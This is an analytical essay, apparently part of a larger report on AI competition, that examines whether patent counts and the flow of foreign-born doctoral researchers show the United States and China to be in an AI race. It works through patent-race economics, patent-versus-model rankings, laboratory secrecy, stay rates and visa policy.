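Chinese patents cite American ones more than five times as often as American patents cite Chinese ones. Applied to these citations and the patent totals for the same period, Fang and colleagues' formula gives 0.64 for Chinese inventors and 0.01 for American ones. These figures exaggerate the difference, because most of the Chinese patents are recent and earlier patents could not have cited them. Fang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the measure separately for each year.

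Stanford HAI's statement is therefore probably a mistake, perhaps from reading its citation chart backwards. Its new edition adds a year of data and assigns patents to countries by office instead of by applicant, but these changes seem unlikely to reverse a fivefold difference.

Fang and colleagues also find that the imbalance is greater in AI than in other technologies. Chinese AI patents are more likely than other Chinese patents to cite American ones, while American AI patents are less likely than other American patents to cite Chinese ones. The imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. Since about 2005, inventors in each country have become more willing to cite the other's patents, and political tension had not reversed this trend by 2023. These findings fit ChinaTalk's view that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones.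 However, lawyers and examiners also add citations, sometimes to patents the inventor has never read.

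## Whether patents create a race between nations

Even a perfect count of AI patents would not show how patents relate to the rivalry between the United States and China. People who speak of a "patent race" might mean that patents make the two countries hurry, that patents show which country is ahead, or just that patent counts make people believe in a race. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

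### Races between firms

Economists have studied patent races since the 1970s, mostly as contests between companies. Several firms spend money on the same invention, the first to file gets the exclusive right to it, and the others have spent their money for nothing. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each firm chooses how much to invest, and a firm that invests more tends to succeed sooner, but the timing is still random.

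Suppose two firms want a patent worth $100 million. Each can open a small laboratory for $10 million, which would take five years on average to make the invention, or a large one for $25 million, which would take two and a half. Write *h* for a laboratory's yearly rate of success (0.2 if small, 0.4 if large) and discount future money at 10 percent a year. A firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is then

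100 × *h*<sub>own</sub> / (*h*<sub>own</sub> + *h*<sub>rival</sub> + 0.1) − cost.

| | Firm 2 opens a small laboratory | Firm 2 opens a large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 opens a small laboratory** | 30, 30 | 18.6, 32.1 |
| **Firm 1 opens a large laboratory** | 32.1, 18.6 | 19.4, 19.4 |

A large laboratory is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both firms open one. With two large laboratories instead of two small ones, the invention arrives after 15 months on average rather than 30, but the firms together spend $50 million rather than $20 million, and each expects to earn $19.4 million rather than $30 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. Society as a whole still benefits if the invention is worth more than about $340 million to it, because getting it 15 months sooner then justifies the extra $30 million.

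Loury finds more generally that extra competitors make the invention arrive sooner, but that firms invest more than would be best for them as a group. Not all the duplication is waste, because a race can make success more likely when inventors have different ideas for solving a problem (Belleflamme 2014, *Patent races*). In the example, two small laboratories together earn $60 million, slightly more than the $56.7 million that one small laboratory would earn alone.

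In Loury's model, past research doesn't improve a firm's chances, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues object in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this isn't really a race. In their model, experience accumulates. If both firms would lose money by racing to the end and the follower can never overtake the leader, the follower drops out at once, even if the lead is tiny. The follower may stay in if it can leapfrog the leader, for example by being first to a preliminary discovery or by working unobserved for a while. Firms then compete hard when they are nearly level, and the follower gives up once the leader is far enough ahead.

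*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) predicts that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Laboratory experiments support this only in part. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), players tried hardest when tied. But in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind.

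Real patent races are less decisive than the races in these models. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) looked for pairs of American applications that claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, so that neither applicant could have read the other's. They found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in such a race. The loser often still got a narrower patent and invented around the winner's. Winners were 11 percent more likely to do related research afterwards, but winning made no detectable difference to a company's total research spending or profits. The largest companies won and lost about equally often.

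### From firms to nations

Patents do create a race, but the winner is a company or a university rather than a nation. If Google files for a patent an hour before Microsoft, the United States is no further ahead of China. National totals can also depend on a single company. According to *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a 2026 report by WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, Japan recently overtook South Korea in patents on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content), largely because the technology investor SoftBank filed nearly 3,000 applications in 2023.

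China's state-owned companies and universities come closer to competing on the nation's behalf. But a Chinese patent held by the electricity company State Grid restricts only those who want to use the invention in China, most of whom are probably Chinese.

Patents bind only in the country that grants them, which changes the economists' game. Suppose Tencent invents a way to train models and patents it only in China. Once the application is public, Google can no longer patent the method in the United States, because it isn't new, but Google can use it there free of charge. The loser in Loury's model gets nothing, but here Google gets the invention and lacks only the right to exclude others. Filing in a single jurisdiction is usual in generative AI, where only about 9 percent of the patent families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more. WIPO notes that Chinese applicants file mostly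 at home.

Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) warns that Chinese and Japanese companies may extend their patents abroad as their portfolios mature, and that Western companies could then face demands for licence fees. This commercial risk is real, but an applicant normally has to start seeking foreign protection within a year of first filing, so older inventions filed only in China will stay unprotected elsewhere.

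A patent also publishes the invention. A government that thought it was in a race for military power would hardly want its companies to describe their best work where a rival's engineers can read it. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite evidence that competition in patent races speeds up disclosure, which would make a patent race even less useful to a country that wants to stay ahead. But the 18-month delay before publication limits how much disclosure helps the rival. If the American lead is six to nine months, as Sacks said, China would on average reach the same point before it could read about the invention.

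Finally, a patent doesn't stop a rival state from building the same system at home. Even where a patent applies, governments can generally authorise the use of the invention for their own purposes, usually with compensation. The people who most fear losing to China are concerned with who builds superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their view the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first to build it gains such an advantage that it can easily neutralise every opponent's defences. Whoever had that advantage wouldn't need a patent, and holding one wouldn't protect anyone else.

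Patent theory is limited in what it can predict about states, because a state that drops out of a contest for military power is still exposed to whatever its rival builds. It may therefore carry on long after a firm in a patent race would have given up to save money and work on something else.

The claim that patents cause a race between nations is weak. Patents can cause races between companies, and when those companies come from different countries, their governments may take an interest. A government can also choose to compete for a high patent count, as China seems to have done through subsidies and targets, but a rival's high count does not harm a country that ignores it.

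### Patent holders and model builders

Even if patents don't cause a race, they could still show who is ahead. In that case, the companies with the most AI patents should tend to build the best models. Fang and colleagues find that IBM holds the most American AI patents in all seven fields they study. In generative AI, WIPO lists the largest patent holders as SoftBank, Tencent, the insurer Ping An, Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. State Grid is sixth, ahead of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

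The list of companies that build AI models looks very different from the list of those that file AI patents. Stanford HAI reports how many "notable" AI models each organisation released in 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. *Inventing AI* (2026), by IFI CLAIMS, and *IFI CLAIMS* (2026), an announcement by its parent company, Digital Science, give the number of AI patent applications that companies filed in the United States that year.

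| Company | US AI patent applications, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | not listed |
| Google | 671 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 585 | not listed |
| IBM | 460 | not listed |
| Nvidia | 401 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 11 |
| xAI | none found | 5 |
| DeepSeek | none found | 4 |

Google is the only company near the top of both columns. The American figures understate Alibaba, which patents mainly in China, and they probably miss applications that are still secret. But a comparison within China gives much the same result. In Fang and colleagues' ranking of Chinese AI patent holders up to 2023, Tencent comes first, Baidu second and Alibaba tenth. In 2025, Alibaba released eleven notable models and Baidu one, while Tencent isn't among the twenty organisations Stanford HAI lists. IFI CLAIMS could find no patents anywhere on the technology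 of DeepSeek, whose model shook American stock markets that January. National differences in patent law can't explain this mismatch between patents and models, since all four companies are Chinese.

Patent counts and model counts also rank the two countries differently. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, although China's patent office grants several times as many AI patents as the American one. The model count is also crude, because it depends on Epoch AI's judgement, gives minor and major releases the same weight, and can't be converted into months of lead. But it does count AI systems, and the frontier depends on how good those systems are. Patents are poor evidence for premise 3, that the rival is close enough to overtake. They may be better evidence of which companies expect to sell AI-related products, and where.

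### Why the laboratories keep secrets

The leading laboratories hold few patents partly because secrecy suits them better. Sidney Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, explains that a trade secret needs no application and can last indefinitely, whereas a technology can become obsolete before its patent is granted. Much of an AI company's advantage, such as its training data, its tuning methods and its knowledge of what failed, often cannot be patented. A patent on a training method would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely tell how a competitor trained its model.

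OpenAI is less hostile to patents than people often think. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) calls the company's reputation for relying on secrets years out of date. It reports that eleven OpenAI patents and applications had appeared that year and that the company was paying for accelerated grants. OpenAI has since promised to use its patents only defensively. IFI CLAIMS counts 35 OpenAI filings worldwide in 2025, while WIPO counts 35 in the company's entire portfolio late that year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but the number is tiny either way. According to WIPO, these patents cover product features such as code generation and text editing, not the design of the underlying models.

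Anthropic's portfolio is smaller still, at about seventeen patent families, nearly all bought from others, according to the patent-data company PatentVest (2026). The oldest predate Anthropic, and patent records list IBM on them. Musk has said that "patents are for the weak".

Companies are also revealing less in other ways. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. The knowledge that matters most at the frontier is therefore largely missing from patents, and researchers could not recover it by classifying or weighing patents better.

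### Inventions made by AI

AI could change this by producing inventions itself. In Loury's model, cheaper research draws more firms into each race and brings inventions sooner, so filings might rise quickly if AI makes research cheaper. The figures so far show little sign of this. Patent families on generative AI doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, but WIPO attributes the surge to the research that followed ChatGPT's release. The count covers inventions about AI, whether or not AI helped to make them.

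The United States and China both require a human inventor. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022 that an AI system can't be an inventor, and the American patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool that people use. The Chinese patent office's December 2024 guidelines also require inventors to be human. An engineer who develops an idea with an AI system's help can still apply. An invention that no human conceived shouldn't get a patent in either country, though an examiner can't easily tell how much a named inventor contributed.

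Moreno (2025) points out in *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works* that trade secrets have no such requirement. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a law review article, observes that AI can already create valuable information with little or no human input. Leading laboratories will have another reason to keep their results secret if AI takes over more of their research. Patents could then become more numerous and reveal even less about the most advanced work.

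### How patents feed the belief in a race

The claim that patent counts encourage people to believe in a race is more plausible. The business news site PYMNTS reported an earlier WIPO count, published in 2024, under the headline *UN: China Leads World's GenAI Patent Race*. In a July 2026 press release, WIPO itself described a "race to protect" generative AI inventions, although it said that large companies were leading it. IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data, advised investors to examine patents before betting on which companies might win the AI race. An investor who relied on the number of American applications in 2025 would have favored Samsung, which had almost a hundred times as many as Anthropic.

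These examples show that people describe patent counts as a race, but not that the counts changed anyone's mind. American fears of losing to China had other sources, including the Chinese government's 2017 plan and DeepSeek's success, which it achieved without patents. The counts probably strengthen a belief that would exist anyway. Strengthening it could still matter if developers become less careful when a contest looks close, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

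People already use this belief to argue about patent law. American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and the law firm Foley & Lardner thinks this makes AI inventions harder to protect in the United States than in China, Japan or South Korea. John Squires, director of the American patent office, has said that refusing to patent AI innovations as a category "jeopardizes America's leadership in this critical emerging technology". Making patents easier to get might encourage some companies to invest more in research. It would also raise the American patent count straight away, even if no American model improved.

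## How much US research depends on foreign-born doctoral students

People who think the rival is close enough to overtake the United States (premise 3) also point to where American researchers come from. Students from abroad earn most US computing doctorates, and China sends more science and engineering doctoral students to the United States than any other country does. The American lead therefore seems to depend on people who could take their skills to the rival. But this matters for a pause only if enough of them leave, or stop coming, to slow the United States within the months or years a pause might last.

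### Who counts as foreign

Published figures on foreign researchers cover several overlapping groups. Foreign-born people are those born outside the United States and its territories, including those who have since become citizens. A temporary visa holder is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. An international student is usually someone enrolled on a student visa. Suppose a woman moves from Shanghai to the United States for a doctorate, stays to work, and later becomes a citizen. She is foreign-born throughout, an international student until she graduates, and a temporary visa holder until she gets permanent residence. A colleague who came to the United States at three and grew up as a permanent resident is also foreign-born, but was never an international student.

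The share of foreign researchers depends heavily on whether the count includes everyone born abroad or only temporary residents. In 2023, 46 percent of people with doctorates in American science and engineering jobs were foreign-born, but only 10 percent were temporary residents, according to *STEM Talent*, from the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Among computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, 57 percent were foreign-born and 71 percent were US citizens. These groups overlap because about half of the foreign-born scientists had become citizens.

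Many foreign-born researchers also did not earn their doctorates in the United States. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026), a paper on what restricting international students would cost, reports that foreign-born people make up 49 percent of workers with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Foreign-born people with American doctorates make up 35 percent of those workers.

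Shares of new doctorates vary too. The figures below come from NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*; Clemens and colleagues; *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF; and *Immigrants in U.S. Doctoral Programs*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration.

| Doctorates | Group | Year | Share | Source |
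|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Temporary visa holders, among graduates who reported their citizenship | 2024 | 38% | NCSES |
| Science and engineering | Temporary visa holders, among all graduates | 2024 | 36% | ITIF |
| STEM, by the Department of Homeland Security's list | Neither citizens nor permanent residents | 2023 | 44% | Clemens and colleagues |
| All fields | Temporary visa holders | 2022 | 35% | Center for Immigration Studies |
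| All fields | Immigrants of every status | 2022 | 47% | Center for Immigration Studies |

NCSES leaves out about 2,000 graduates who didn't report their citizenship, while ITIF keeps them in the total. Clemens and colleagues count about 39,000 doctorates, compared with NCSES's 46,000, probably because their list includes fewer degrees in fields such as psychology, where temporary visa holders earn only 9 percent. The 47 percent figure follows from the Center's finding that temporary visa holders earned three-quarters of immigrants' doctorates.

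By NCSES's measure, foreign doctoral students' share in science and engineering was 39 percent in 2023 and 38 percent in 2024. Over the past 20 years it has ranged from 35 percent in 2010 to 41 percent in 2007. American science therefore depends on foreign students about as much now as it did while the country was building its lead in AI.

Computing depends on them much more. In 2024, temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of doctorates in computing, 54 percent in engineering and 51 percent in mathematics. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* gives 58 percent for computing, again because it includes people who didn't report their citizenship in its total. It also cites White House economists who found that 59 percent of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022 went to noncitizens, who may include permanent residents. American universities awarded only 2,982 computing doctorates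 in 2024, about 1,700 of them to temporary visa holders.

### How many stay

The stay rate is the share of foreign doctoral graduates still living in the United States a given number of years after the degree. The National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, publishes stay rates every two years. According to NCSES's *International Comparisons and Global Competitiveness*, 73 percent of the temporary visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023, as were 68 percent of those who graduated between 2012 and 2014. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) breaks these figures down.

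| Group | After about 5 years | After about 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
| Computing and mathematics | 75% | 76% |
| Engineering | 80% | 71% |
| Social sciences | 49% | 49% |
| Citizens of China | 83% | 85% |
| Citizens of India | 86% | 75% |
| Citizens of Iran | 97% | 96% |
| Citizens of South Korea | 50% | 45% |

The two columns describe different people, so the higher ten-year figure for China doesn't mean anyone came back. The drop for India might mean that Indian graduates tend to leave later, perhaps because of the long wait for permanent residence, or that the earlier graduates were always less likely to stay. The social sciences also lower the average, and without them the five-year rate would be about 77 percent.

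US research depends on foreign-born doctoral students even after allowing for those who leave. If every American graduate stayed in the country, temporary visa holders would make up about 31 percent of the science and engineering graduates still there after five years, and about 54 percent of those in computing.

Stay rates have risen since 2003. The five-year rate fell from 64 percent that year to 62 percent in 2009, then climbed to 73 percent in 2023. The ten-year rate rose from 54 percent in 2003 to a peak of 72 percent in 2017, then fell to 68 percent in 2023. NCSES warns that figures from before 2011 may not be comparable with later ones because the underlying data changed. But the five-year rate rose seven percentage points between 2011 and 2023, so there was no sign by then that foreign graduates were becoming less willing to stay.

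In 2024, 85 percent of temporary visa holders who already had a definite job or research position had it in the United States, and in computing 90 percent did. These higher figures leave out graduates without definite plans, some of whom have to go home.

Few Chinese graduates of American doctoral programs return to China to work. Of the 15,850 who earned doctorates between 2017 and 2019, about 2,700 were living outside the United States in 2023, or about 900 for each year of graduation, and not all of them were in China. Chinese universities awarded about 53,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2022, so even if 900 graduates returned each year, they would add less than 2 percent to the number China trains. However, they may be better researchers than the average graduate of a Chinese doctoral program, and a few exceptional researchers could matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

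The official stay rates may be slightly too high, because graduates who have moved abroad are less likely to answer an American survey. Clemens and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the number of foreign students who graduated in a given year with an estimate of how many of them still live in the United States. They estimate a ten-year stay rate of roughly 65 percent, compared with the official 68 percent.

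The best-known figures for AI are from the late 2010s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates. It found that about 90 percent of the international graduates took a job in the United States and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China. The official five-year stay rate for computing and mathematics in 2023 is a little lower, at 75 percent, but it includes many people who don't work on AI, so it can't show that AI researchers have become more likely to leave.

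### Following graduates through their papers

Official surveys normally give each group's stay rate at a single date. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, track graduates over time through the papers they publish. They start with the dissertations of roughly 800,000 people who earned STEM doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2019. A machine-learning model, trained on careers that researchers had entered themselves in a public register, matches these graduates to their scientific papers up to 2024. If a graduate's papers start to list an employer in another country, Shvadron and colleagues infer that the graduate has moved there.

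Shvadron and colleagues find that about 10 percent of graduates leave the US within five years, 20 percent within ten and 25 percent within 15. This is roughly consistent with the official figures, which imply that 27 percent of temporary visa holders leave within about five years. Shvadron and colleagues also count American graduates, who presumably leave less often. If 42 percent of graduates are foreign and 27 percent of those leave, the foreign leavers alone make up 11 percent of all graduates.

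The 25 percent in the title can therefore mislead. Shvadron and colleagues note that the share of graduates who leave the US within 15 years is about half the share who are foreign. If nearly all of those who leave are foreign, about half of foreign graduates leave within that time.

The study also covers only people to whom the model could match at least five papers. It misses many graduates who join a company and stop publishing, which is a serious gap in AI. Among 2024 computing graduates who had a US job lined up, excluding temporary research posts, only 28 percent were going to work in academia.

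Shvadron and colleagues say in their abstract that leave rates are higher in AI, but their paper gives only a range of 20 to 30 percent within 15 years, which includes the overall figure of 25 percent. AI graduates do seem to leave more often than biotechnology graduates, whose rate is below 20 percent. But the 15-year figures can only cover people who graduated by 2009, before deep learning transformed the field, when AI researchers had far less reason to stay near San Francisco than today's graduates do.

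About half of the 2015 to 2019 graduates who left within five years went to Asia. Of those who moved to East and South Asia, 40 percent went to China. So about a fifth of those who left, or 2 percent of all graduates, moved to China within five years, which is close to what CSET found for AI.

Shvadron and colleagues also argue that the United States benefits from the graduates who leave. They use patents that cite the graduates' papers as an indicator of who uses the science. American patent owners account for about 70 percent of worldwide patent citations to papers the graduates published before leaving, and about 50 percent of those to papers they published afterwards. The destination country's share rises from about 2 percent to 10 percent. Most of the share the United States loses therefore seems to go to third countries.

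The 50 percent is about the same as American patent owners' share of patent citations to foreign science in general. So once these scientists have left, the US seems to get no more from their work than from that of scientists it never trained. Patents are also a poor guide to frontier AI, since the leading laboratories hold so few.

Those who stay are also somewhat more productive early in their careers. For example, their papers receive 10 percent more citations from patents. Shvadron and colleagues think the better scientists are more likely to stay, but they can't rule out that working in the United States makes people more productive.

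### What foreign students add to research

A high foreign share of doctorates doesn't show how much research would be lost without foreign students. Strong departments attract foreign students, grants and good professors, so they would publish more than weak departments even if foreign students contributed nothing. To measure the students' effect, economists need changes in enrolment that are unrelated to the quality of the departments.

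Events abroad can change the number of foreign students in American departments for reasons unrelated to the departments' research. If a crisis in one country keeps its students at home, for example, departments that usually recruit there lose students. Clemens and colleagues cite two studies of such events, by Stuen and colleagues in 2012 and by Gaulé and Piacentini in 2013, and report that innovation and discovery in American departments increased when events overseas brought more foreign doctoral students to the United States.

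This is good evidence that foreign doctoral students add to research and don't merely attend departments that were already productive. But both studies predate the current AI boom, and progress at the frontier now depends heavily on computing power, which extra students don't supply. Academic departments may also be a poor model for a company that has thousands of chips and keeps its results secret.

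Looking beyond doctoral students, Clemens and colleagues cite an estimate that immigrant inventors account for 32 percent of American innovation, partly because they make their American-born colleagues more productive. They also report that 70 percent of the American AI companies with the most venture capital have at least one immigrant founder who first came to the country as a student.

The second figure shows that people who came to the US as students matter to American AI, but it overstates how much, because a company counts if it has just one such founder. If every company had three founders and a third of all founders had come as students, about 70 percent of companies would have at least one by chance. Many of these founders may also have come for a bachelor's or master's degree and never started a doctorate.

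### Whether they displace Americans

Critics object that foreign students take places that Americans would otherwise fill. If so, losing them would hurt the country much less than one would expect from their numbers. The Center for Immigration Studies points out that the number of doctorates earned by US-born people has risen only slightly since 1974, while the number earned by immigrants has risen much more. CSET similarly found that the number of domestic graduate students in AI-related programmes had not increased since 1990.

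But science and engineering doctorates earned by citizens and permanent residents rose by 61 percent between 2004 and 2024, according to NCSES. The Center's figure looks worse partly because it includes the humanities, education and business, where Americans earn fewer doctorates than they used to, and partly because NCSES also counts immigrants with permanent residence. Neither figure shows whether foreign students displace Americans, who may avoid doctorates for other reasons. For example, a good American programmer can earn a high salary straight after a bachelor's degree, whereas a foreign student may need a doctorate to get into the country.

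A better test is whether American enrolment falls when foreign enrolment rises for some unrelated reason. In their review of this research, Clemens and colleagues report no systematic displacement of American students at the national level, overall or in STEM, apart from some effects on particular groups. In some cases American enrolment rose, partly because universities used foreign students' fees to expand their courses. That explanation fits master's students better than doctoral students in the sciences, because universities usually pay those doctoral students.

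Several studies find that foreign students displace Americans at the most selective research universities, where places are scarce. Clemens and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence about the whole country, since a student who misses a place at Yale can study elsewhere. They are probably right about the total number of scientists. But displacement at the top departments matters if those departments train a disproportionate share of the people who advance frontier AI, because the Americans who lose places there might have been among them.

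Clemens and colleagues reason that if extra foreign students don't push Americans out, Americans won't replace foreign students who stop coming. This doesn't necessarily follow for a large, sudden fall in foreign students, which would leave departments with empty places and unspent money. Even then, the Americans who filled those places would take years to train.

Foreigners who trained elsewhere could arrive sooner. Companies can sponsor only 85,000 new skilled workers a year on H-1B visas, the main American work visa for graduates, so a visa that a former student doesn't use can go to somebody else. Clemens and colleagues doubt that this would make up for the loss. In 2008 the government let foreign STEM graduates work for 29 months after their degrees instead of 12, and by 2019 six times as many were working after their degrees. If they had been competing with workers abroad for a fixed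 number of visas, fewer of those workers should have arrived, but Clemens and colleagues see little sign of a drop. They admit that the evidence is indirect, and elsewhere in the paper they expect some replacement within the visa limits.

### Losing a third of them

Clemens and colleagues estimate what would happen if the number of foreign STEM graduates entering the American workforce fell by a third and stayed there. They chose a third as a cautious guess at the combined effect of proposed visa restrictions. In one survey they cite, prospective students put their chance of enrolling in the United States at 67 percent under existing rules and 48 percent if they couldn't work there after graduating. The survey reached 611 people through recruitment companies, so it is only a rough guide to what students would do.

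The estimate also assumes that the remaining graduates stay at the same rate as before and that nobody replaces the missing ones. Foreign-born people with American doctorates make up 34.6 percent of STEM workers with doctorates, so losing a third of them would shrink that workforce by 11.5 percent.

This estimate is probably too high, because the 34.6 percent includes immigrants who came as children or already had permanent residence, and limits on international students wouldn't affect them. If temporary visa holders make up three-quarters of the group, as they do among immigrants earning doctorates, the loss is about 8.6 percent.

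The loss would also take decades to reach that level. Clemens and colleagues present the 11.5 percent as the result of a cut lasting from 2003 to 2023, but many people working in 2023 had graduated before 2003. The full loss would occur only after they had all retired.

They then estimate the cost to the economy, this time including people with bachelor's and master's degrees. A third fewer foreign graduates would eventually shrink the college-educated STEM workforce by 6.2 percent, or 0.29 percent of the American labour force. Using earlier research on how foreign STEM workers affect productivity in American cities, they calculate that productivity growth would fall by 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points a year. After ten years, the economy would be 0.8 to 1.6 percent smaller than otherwise, a loss of $240 billion to $481 billion a year at its present size.

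But this calculation applies the full 6.2 percent loss from the first year. If the loss built up evenly over 20 years, the economic cost after ten years would be about a quarter as large. The productivity figures also come from comparing cities, and one city may gain partly by drawing business away from another. People with doctorates make up about 15 percent of the foreign-born, American-educated workers in the estimate, so it reflects master's graduates in ordinary companies more than AI researchers.

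The speed of the loss matters most for a pause. About 16,900 foreign students earned STEM doctorates in 2023, and about 79 percent of foreign doctoral graduates start work in the United States straight away. Losing a third of those who start work there would mean about 4,500 fewer researchers a year, or 0.7 percent of the country's STEM workers with doctorates. After a two-year pause, that workforce would be about 1.4 percent smaller than without the loss. This would barely affect a lead measured in months, unless the missing people were exceptionally important.

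A fall in applications would take even longer to matter. The computing departments that the Computing Research Association tracks received 29,071 doctoral applications from international students in 2025 and 6,419 from domestic ones. If international applications fell by a third, departments would still have more than the 15,469 they received in 2022, though they might have to accept weaker students.

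A decline seems to have begun. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that the number of new doctoral students in computer science, American and foreign together, fell by 15 percent in 2025. For autumn 2026, the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) reports fewer international applications to doctoral programmes and fewer offers of admission. Doctoral students do research while they study, so universities will notice their absence quickly, but most who started in 2025 won't graduate until about 2030. The United States could lose ground much faster if researchers who already work there left.

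## Whether countries are in a race for researchers

Countries can win or lose researchers because a person usually works in one place at a time. When a Chinese company hires a researcher, American companies usually can't employ that person. A researcher who leaves the United States can also start work for a rival at once, while American universities need about five years to train a replacement.

The contest for researchers is closer to open-ended competition than to a race, because no country wins them for good. They can move again, and universities produce new ones every year. Researchers' discoveries are even harder for a country to keep, because anyone can use them once they are published.

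Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University in China, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, note that many American startups now build on Moonshot's open Kimi models because they are good and cheap. The United States therefore still benefits from Yang's work, which makes up for some of what it lost when he left.

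The leading American companies probably gained much less, because a company that is ahead has little to learn from a follower's model. Moonshot also got things it doesn't share, such as Yang's judgement and the staff he trains. If his work moved China forward by two weeks and the United States by one, both countries would be better off, but the American lead would shrink by a week.

Researchers are more valuable to rival employers when they know things that haven't been published. Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, left to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Someone in that position knows which methods worked and which failed, which Tencent couldn't learn from published papers. Such knowledge goes out of date. If OpenAI were nine months ahead, knowing its current methods would save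 Tencent nine months at most. But as the leading laboratories publish less, more of what a researcher knows benefits only their employer.

### Fewer arrivals, few departures

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since 2017, including 80 percent in the last year. But its supporting figures are for net inflow (arrivals minus departures). As a 12-month rolling average, net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

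Net inflow can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only slightly. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive and 675 leave in one year, and 900 arrive and 874 leave in a later year. Arrivals fall by 10 percent, but net inflow falls from 325 to 26, or by 92 percent. Stanford HAI reports only net inflow, so we can't tell how much of the actual fall came from fewer arrivals and how much from more departures.

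The migration numbers are also small. If the averages are monthly, as they appear to be, the United States gained about 3,900 AI authors and inventors in 2022 and 310 in 2025. It had 220,520 of them in 2025, so migration was still adding about 0.1 percent a year. Migration at the 2022 rate would have added 1.8 percent. The difference would matter a great deal over a decade but not much during a one-year pause.

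The figures leave out talent in China, so they don't show that China is winning either. None of the other countries they cover gained many people. Saudi Arabia's net inflow was 3.1 and Denmark's was 2.1, while India had the largest net outflow, at 16.9. Researchers who would once have moved to the United States may have stayed at home or gone to China, and these data can't distinguish between the two.

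Sheehan and Zhuang provide better evidence on China. They followed 100 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who were at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Those 87 stayed through visa delays, the pandemic and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

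This may slightly overstate how many stayed in the country, because Sheehan and Zhuang classify institutions by their headquarters. A researcher who moved to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would still count as working at an American institution. The ten who went to Chinese institutions were unusually influential. Two founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

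China has gained far more from researchers who never left. The Paulson Institute, an American organisation that promotes ties with China, sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022. Chinese institutions' share of authors rose from 11 to 28 percent, while American institutions' share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Among authors at American institutions, the share who had graduated from Chinese universities rose from 27 to 38 percent. Multiplying these shares shows that Chinese graduates at American institutions made up about 16 percent of all authors in both years. They held steady as a share of the world's top researchers, but China was producing many more and keeping most of the extra ones. Even at Moonshot, whose four core founders all graduated from Tsinghua, only two went on to study and work in the United States, according to *Chinese AI talents choosing homeland instead of US sparks online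 buzz* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Newer evidence suggests that people are leaving the United States, though it isn't specific to AI. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the non-citizens who earned physics doctorates at American universities in 2025 had left the country about six months later, nearly double the share a year before. The American Institute of Physics, which collected the figures, attributes the change partly to visa policy and cuts in science funding, but it has no data on the graduates' own reasons. The share of US citizens who left also rose, from 5 percent to about 12 percent over two years, which American visa rules can't explain. Dan Gross, a professor at Duke University, points out that departures have been nearly as high before and wants another year or two of data.

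### American fees and Chinese visas

Since 2025 the Trump administration has mostly tried to make moving to the United States harder, whereas one would expect a country racing for researchers to make it easier.

| American measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B proclamation, September 2025 | Charge employers $100,000 for a new skilled worker from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but courts have blocked it |
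| Separate H-1B fee | Charge $103,265 for visas under the annual limit | Proposal |
| Limit on student stays, July 2026 | Replace open-ended stays with fixed periods, generally of up to four years | A court blocked it in September 2026 |
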